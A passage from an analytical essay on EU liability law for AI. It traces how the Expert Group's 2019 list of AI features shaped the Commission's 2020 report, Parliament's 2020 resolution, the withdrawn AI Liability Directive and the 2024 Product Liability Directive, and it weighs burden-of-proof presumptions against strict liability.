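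The result depends on how the court groups the causes, and the experts did not say which ones belong to the retailer. A retailer that carefully bought a robot with a hidden defect has done nothing wrong, so in a claim based on fault there is a good argument for leaving the defect out. Without it, the retailer's share falls to 40%, and the case for shifting the burden largely disappears. The combined likelihood is also only one of the six factors, and the experts did not propose a rule that 50% is always enough. A court would rarely have figures this precise.

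Strict operator liability avoids most of these problems, and the experts include delivery robots in public places among the candidates for it. The pedestrian would only have to show that the risk of operating the robot had materialised, and the retailer could then try to recover the money from the producer. The claim could still fail because of the hacker or the teenagers, since some existing strict liability rules excuse the operator when a third party intervened. The experts wanted legislators to reconsider such exceptions.

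### Easier proof or a different liable party

Bertolini and Episcopo object that the Expert Group relied too heavily on rules of evidence. A victim would get help only if the difficulty of proof was "disproportionate", and courts could interpret that word very differently. A victim who no longer had to prove a defect might still have to prove that it caused the injury. If each country wrote its own version of these rules, the law would become more fragmented.

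Bertolini and Episcopo make a similar point about breaches of safety rules. The experts would reverse the burden of proof when a product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. If a hacker enters a home network in a way typical of insecure household devices, and the victim shows that a connected kettle broke a cybersecurity rule, the kettle's producer would have to prove that another device was responsible. But the victim first has to show that the kettle broke the rule. Bertolini and Episcopo compare the cost of this to that of certifying a product, an expense that smaller companies often find excessive.

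The Expert Group expected logging to reduce the imbalance of information. Producers would have to build in logging where it is useful and proportionate, and victims would get access to the logs in readable form. In one example, two self-driving cars collide after exchanging signals about which should enter a lane first, and the owner of one refuses to disclose her car's log. The court would presume that her car told the other to go first and then went anyway. If her car had never recorded the data, she would have to pay but could recover the money from its producer. The experts would not require logs everywhere, because a talking doll, for instance, would then have to record a child's conversations.

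Bertolini and Episcopo reply that a company can hand over the log, avoid the presumption and leave the victim with data that only an engineer can interpret. The engineer's fee may exceed the value of a small claim. This is a serious weakness in the logging proposal. It matters most for smart home devices, which the experts generally left outside strict liability. It matters much less for the delivery robot, because the pedestrian would not need to know why the robot hit her.

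The critics would prefer to change who bears the loss, but one of their suggestions is also a rule about proof. It would release the claimant from proving the defect and the causal link, and let the producer or operator contest the presumption. The main difference from the experts' version is that victims would get the benefit automatically for a given class of products, without first having to show that their own case was unusually difficult. Getting the benefit automatically is an advantage for someone deciding whether to hire a lawyer.

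Another complaint concerns the number of defendants. After a self-driving car crashes, the victim might have claims against the producer, the company running its online services, the owner and the driver. Adding a strictly liable operator to product liability makes the list longer, and victims may end up suing the owner, who is the weaker party. To address this, the experts proposed placing strict liability on whichever operator has more control over the risk, and ideally having legislators name that operator in advance. For highly automated cars, this could be the provider that enters the car in a national register. If legislators don't name the operator, the parties could spend the first stage of a lawsuit arguing over who had more control.

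### What an expert could prove

In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (2022), Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined how far a technical expert could get in such a case. They constructed three hypothetical cases using technology already in prototypes or trials, all involving products that move around outside private homes without direct human control. To keep the burden of proof on the victim, they avoided cases that insurance, contracts or strict liability would resolve. They also assumed that the defendant would cooperate and hand over its documentation, training data and logs.

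In the first case, a street-cleaning robot runs into a baby stroller parked in front of an advertising banner with similar colours. The expert might find that the stroller was missing from the robot's list of detected objects and that the sensors had worked properly. These findings could be enough for a provisional case. But the expert might be unable to rule out that the stroller, left with its brake off, had rolled into the robot. The defendant might also show that the same robot would have stopped in slightly different light.

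In the second case, a child runs towards a delivery drone, which lands on the child and then crashes into a parked car. If the drone keeps a list of detected obstacles, the expert can check whether the list includes the child. If a single neural network turns the sensor readings directly into rotor commands, there may be no such list or any other intermediate step that a person can interpret.

The last case involves a school robot that supports autistic children and adapts to the pupils it meets. In one version, it fails to detect a child with darker skin and hits the child. In another, a child becomes psychologically dependent on it over a long period. Here the provider could argue that the robot's behaviour depended on interactions that nobody could have foreseen.

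Fernández Llorca and colleagues concluded that the law should ease the victim's burden of proof, but they left open how. Their cases support the Expert Group's diagnosis and also the critics' doubts about logging, since the expert had the logs and still struggled. But the cases were thought experiments that the researchers chose to expose the difficulty, and they were not tested on a real robot or before a judge, so the study cannot show how often victims would lose. The researchers also pointed out that strict liability may only shift the problem of proof to the operator, who after paying the victim will probably try to recover the money from a producer and may then have to prove the defect. The victim is still better off, and a company that runs a fleet of robots can afford an expert more easily than a victim can.

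Evidence about real claims is less specific to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, Bertolini (2025) argues for strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. Bertolini bases this partly on the record of the 1985 Directive, under which claimants brought few cases and won even fewer. Defects that are too hard to prove would explain this record, but cases may also be rare because companies settle claims, insurers pay, or the sums are too small. The record also covers products of every kind, so it does not separate the effect of opacity or autonomy from the ordinary cost of going to court.

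*Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (2022) argues that liability rules should give everyone involved an incentive to reduce the social cost of accidents efficiently, which favours holding liable whoever can prevent accidents most cheaply. Bertolini finds no evidence that product liability has made companies invest more in safety, and gives more credit to safety regulation and reputation. If that is right, the choice of whom to hold liable should depend less on who could have prevented the accident and more on whom the victim can easily identify and who can insure against the loss. Bertolini expects a strict liability rule that chose the liable party this way to make disclosure duties and presumptions largely redundant.

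## How later EU liability documents used the list

In February 2020, soon after the Expert Group reported, the European Commission published its own account of how AI, connected devices and robots strain safety and liability law. Later that year, the European Parliament asked for legislation in its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*. The Commission proposed the *AI Liability Directive* in 2022, but it never became law. In 2024, the European Parliament and Council adopted *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products*, which is binding. The table traces the seven features from the Expert Group's 2019 report through these four documents.

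| Feature in 2019 | Commission report, 2020 | Parliament resolution, 2020 | AI Liability Directive proposal, 2022 | Product liability directive, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Kept | Kept | Kept | A ground for easing proof |
| Opacity | Paired with autonomy | Kept | Kept | A ground for easing proof |
| Openness | Paired with connectivity | Kept, as updates | Dropped | Manufacturer liable for software it controls |
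| Autonomy | Paired with opacity | Kept, with self-learning | Kept | Ability to keep learning affects expected safety |
| Limited predictability | An effect of other features | Part of the test for high risk | In the impact assessment only | Manufacturer liable for unexpected behaviour |
| Data-drivenness | In the introduction and safety chapter | Kept, as dependence on outside data | Dropped | Some data services count as components |
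| Vulnerability | Under connectivity and openness | Kept | Dropped | Cybersecurity is part of safety |

A later document could resemble the 2019 list without being based on it, because Commission staff had already named four of the features in 2018, and anyone writing about AI and evidence would probably mention complexity and opacity. Citations and shared wording are better signs of borrowing, and they more often involve the Expert Group's remedies than its list.

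### The Commission's report of February 2020

The European Commission mentioned all seven features in one introductory paragraph, added connectivity, and cited nobody for them. It grouped the liability difficulties under three headings. "Complexity" covered the number of parts and companies involved and the unclear distinction between products and services. "Connectivity and openness" covered hacking and defects that appear after the sale. Under "autonomy and opacity", the Commission asked how a victim could show fault when a machine acts without step-by-step instructions and nobody can easily follow its reasoning.

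Three of the Commission's citations of the Expert Group concern remedies. The Commission credits the group with the idea that breaking a safety rule could shift the burden of proof, the idea of strict liability for machines that expose the public to serious harm, and the concern about companies that fail to log data or refuse to share it. It cites the group a fourth time to support its conclusion that existing law can cope in principle, but that the "dimension and combined effect of the challenges of AI" could make it harder to compensate every victim who deserves it. The Expert Group had made this argument about emerging digital technologies as a whole. The Commission applied it to AI alone, without adding evidence that the effects do combine.

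The Commission also noted that complex supply chains are not new, since computers, service robots and transport systems already have them. EU safety law makes the company that puts the final product on the market responsible for all of it, including the software. The liability chapter treats complexity as a serious obstacle for victims. This is consistent with the safety rule, because safety law can name one responsible company, while a victim suing for negligence has to find out which company was at fault. But if complex supply chains are not new, complexity is a reason to help victims of complicated products in general, and only a weak reason for a law about AI.

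The Commission asked for views on strict liability, possibly with compulsory insurance, for AI with a particular risk profile. For all other AI, which it expected to be the large majority, it asked about a lighter burden of proving fault and causation. It did not propose any rules at this point.

### Parliament's resolution of October 2020

In its resolution, the European Parliament listed the Expert Group's report among the documents it had considered, but did not cite it for any particular feature. The clearest sign of borrowing is in the definitions of two kinds of operator. Parliament distinguished a "frontend operator", who decides on the use of a system and benefits from it, from a "backend operator", who continuously defines its features and provides essential support. The Expert Group had used the same two terms with nearly the same definitions.

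The experts would have placed strict liability on whichever operator had more control over the risk. The European Parliament instead wanted to make all operators liable for the whole loss and let them divide it among themselves afterwards according to their control. This is better for victims, who could be compensated without first having to argue about which operator had more control.

The resolution proposes strict liability and compulsory insurance for high-risk autonomous systems. Operators of all other AI systems would be liable unless they proved that they had met their duty of care. Limited predictability, one of the experts' reasons for reform, became part of the test for high risk. A system qualifies if it could cause significant harm "in a manner that is random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". Read literally, this test might exclude a heavy robot from strict liability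 if it injures people in a foreseeable way, however dangerous it is.

Parliament wanted an exhaustive list of high-risk systems to make clear which ones qualified, and wanted the Commission to review it at least every six months. The list moves partway towards the class-by-class approach of Bertolini and Episcopo, who doubted that AI is a useful legal category.

Parliament's list of challenges includes vulnerability, but its inclusion led to little. Parliament reasoned that hacking is a wrongful act, so victims can usually sue the hacker under ordinary fault rules. Extra rules seemed necessary to it only in specific cases, such as when the hacker is untraceable or has no money. Those exceptions could easily cover most attacks.

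### The AI Liability Directive proposal

The Commission used a shorter list in its September 2022 proposal for a directive. Recital 3, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain the directive's purpose, names "opacity, autonomous behaviour and complexity". Recitals 27 and 28 mention only "autonomy and opacity". The Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied the proposal, adds continuous adaptation and lack of predictability. It leaves most problems with software and updates to a separate revision of product liability law.

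The borrowing is partly documented. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission traced the preparatory work to the Expert Group and credited the group with assessing the challenges that some characteristics of AI pose. The impact assessment also cites a page of the 2019 report for its description of autonomy.

The European Commission, however, disagreed with the experts about the scope of the problem. It attributed the difficulty of applying national liability rules to certain kinds of AI, especially because of their autonomy and opacity, and had not found that digital technologies in general cause it. Software that follows rules written by its programmers, such as much factory automation, leaves victims in roughly the same position as any other software. This narrower view is easier to defend than the experts' category of "emerging digital technologies", but it omits part of their argument,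 since a conventional smart home can also leave a victim unable to tell which company's device failed.

The European Commission drew two main rules from its diagnosis. Article 3 concerned evidence about high-risk AI, as defined in the AI Act, the EU's safety law for AI. The AI Act requires companies to keep records about such systems but does not give victims access to those records. A person who suspected that a high-risk system had harmed them could ask the provider or user for evidence. If refused, they could ask a court to order disclosure, even before suing. The person had to show that the claim was plausible, and the court had to limit the order to necessary evidence and protect trade secrets. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume a breach of the relevant duty of care unless the defendant proved otherwise.

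Article 4 created a presumption of causation, but only between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did or failed to do. To rely on it, the claimant had to establish that the defendant had broken a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage. It also had to be reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the system's output, and the claimant had to prove that the output caused the damage.

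The impact assessment also uses the case of the street-cleaning robot and the baby stroller. Suppose the cleaning company ran the robot outside the area its instructions allowed. If the parents prove this breach and show that the robot's failure to stop injured the baby, the court presumes that the breach led to the failure, so the parents need not explain what happened inside the vision software. If the company's only mistake was failing to register the robot with an authority, the presumption does not apply, because registration is unlikely to affect what the robot detects. If the company did everything properly, the parents lose because there is no fault on which to base the presumption.

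For high-risk AI, the presumption would also not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise. For other AI, it would apply only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. The Commission suggested that courts could consider autonomy and opacity in deciding this. These two features from the 2019 list would then have become part of a legal test, although the claimant would not have had to explain them.

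The Commission described rebuttable presumptions as the least interventionist tool. It rejected a full reversal of the burden of proof because greater exposure to liability might discourage innovation. It put off deciding on strict liability until a review five years after the deadline for national legislation, because national traditions differ and the riskiest products were not yet widely available. The Expert Group had been willing to reverse the burden of proving fault in hard cases and to recommend strict liability for some machines immediately.

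The evidence for the proposal consisted mostly of expectations. The European Commission acknowledged that there were no court cases yet, because most AI systems with the troublesome characteristics had not reached the market. In its public consultation, 74% of respondents agreed that victims could struggle to prove a claim involving opaque and complex AI, and 12% disagreed. Among businesses, 41% agreed and 28% disagreed. For Austria, a supporting study estimated that a claim involving AI would add between €6,500 and €58,000 to lawyers' fees. Even an extra €6,500 would rule out many small claims. But few of the companies and insurers the researchers approached took part in the study, and some said it was too early to judge.

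An updated draft, the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024), later adapted the text to the final AI Act. In February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not foresee an agreement, and that it would assess whether to try another approach. The Commission based this decision on political support, which left open whether victims of AI could prove their claims without help.

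### The 2024 Product Liability Directive

Several features that the Commission dropped from its AI proposal reappear as rules in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). The recitals in the directive's final draft explain these rules at length but never mention the Expert Group. Many of the rules resemble the group's recommendations, but nothing in the text shows that they were based on them.

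Openness receives the fullest treatment. Software counts as a product whether it is on a device or in the cloud, so its developer is liable as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. A product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can send it updates. During that time, the manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that a software defect, or the lack of a necessary safety update, arose after the sale. But it is not liable for the lack of an update if it supplied one and the owner did not install it.

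The directive also addresses much of the data problem, for which the Expert Group had no specific remedy. For example, live traffic data for a navigation system counts as a component if the manufacturer supplied it or agreed to its supply, but internet access does not. The European Parliament and Council also went further on hacking than Parliament had in 2020. If weak security makes a product defective, the manufacturer remains fully liable even if a hacker exploited the weakness.

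The neighbour whose property burned after a smoke detector stayed silent is in a better position under these rules. If a product is meant to prevent damage, a court judging whether it is defective must consider whether it failed to do so, and the recitals give smoke alarms as an example. If the neighbour's claim is plausible, the producer must disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the producer does not. The court can also require the producer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. This partly answers Bertolini and Episcopo's objection that victims would receive logs that only an engineer could interpret, though the neighbour may still have to pay someone to check the producer's explanation.

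Article 10(4) is the rule closest to the experts' concern with opacity and complexity. It applies when technical or scientific complexity, or some other cause, makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or the link is likely, and the court presumes it unless the manufacturer disproves it. The claimant has to argue that the difficulty is excessive but does not have to prove it or explain how the AI system works.

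The effect depends on each country's standard of proof. If a court that normally requires near-certainty accepts that the pedestrian faces excessive difficulty, her 70% case about the braking software should now be enough, although the directive does not give a percentage for "likely". She gains much less in Ireland, where the usual standard of proof is lower.

The biggest departure from the 2019 report is that the European Parliament and Council kept the development risk defence, which the Expert Group wanted to abolish for emerging digital technologies. Member states that already exclude the defence may continue to do so, but they can introduce new exclusions only for specific categories of product, and only if the exclusions are proportionate and serve the public interest. The defence also depends on what people could have discovered at any time while the manufacturer controlled the product.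 A carmaker that still sends updates may therefore be unable to defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect when the car was sold.

It is unclear how the defence applies to learning systems. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer could reply that nobody could have discovered the particular defect. A court would then have to decide whether knowing that a system might behave unexpectedly counts as being able to discover the defect. If it does not, the defence could protect manufacturers in the cases that led the experts to oppose it.

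The directive is also narrower than the experts' analysis. It applies to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so if a careful hospital's surgical robot injures a patient, the directive covers the robot's maker but not the hospital. The pedestrian can now claim for a laptop she uses mainly for work, because the directive excludes only property used exclusively for professional purposes. The café that lost a day's takings still has no claim under the directive.

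Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. They must publish final appeal judgments under it, and the Commission must collect these in a public database. The Commission must also evaluate the directive by 9 December 2030. The database could provide some of the evidence about real claims that the Expert Group and the Commission lacked, but it won't include cases that settle or end in a lower court.

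### Does AI need a liability law of its own?

The 2024 directive is good evidence that general law can handle many of the liability problems AI raises. Its rule on excessive difficulty covers machine learning, innovative medical devices and the link between a medicine and an illness, and courts can apply it without deciding whether a product is "AI". The European Parliament had acknowledged in 2020 that many AI systems are not so different from other technologies, some of which run on even more complex software. Businesses were less worried than other respondents to the Commission's 2022 consultation. About 52% of them disagreed that it was uncertain how national liability rules would apply to AI, though they had an interest in keeping those rules unchanged.

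But general product law does not help every victim. If a recruitment system unfairly rejects an applicant, the discrimination alone does not give the applicant a claim under the 2024 directive. A company also cannot use the directive to claim for its own losses when an AI agent breaks into its network, because the directive compensates only natural persons. Both victims have to rely mainly on national law, which usually means proving fault.

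The withdrawn proposal would have helped with such claims for any victim and any kind of damage that national law recognised. It would also have fitted into national systems without changing their basic definitions of fault or damage. Its weakness was that the victim would still have had to show fault first. Against the provider of a high-risk system, this meant showing a breach of particular AI Act requirements, such as those on the quality of training data. An applicant might need an expert to do that, even with the documents.

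Strict liability removes the need to establish fault. The European Parliament defended it on the ground that people in public places often do not know that an AI system is operating near them and have no contract with its operator. In the delivery robot example, the injured pedestrian would still need strict liability, because an original defect was only 30% likely and the new product liability rules would probably not help her. Bertolini also favours strict liability in a 2025 study for Parliament. Most businesses in the Commission's consultation considered it disproportionate.

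A remotely driven delivery robot could injure a pedestrian just as badly as an AI-driven one of the same weight and speed. A legislator could make the operators of all such robots strictly liable, whatever software they use. The features on the 2019 list support easier proof more directly than they support strict liability, but the 2024 directive shows that legislators can ease proof for complex technology in general. So the features justify changes to liability law, but they don't show that those changes should apply only to AI.

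The European Commission limited its proposal to AI because it considered a broad harmonisation of tort law unpromising, given how entrenched national traditions are. It acknowledged that differences between national liability laws also affect traditional products. A law about AI alone would have required member states to change less, but it still did not win agreement.
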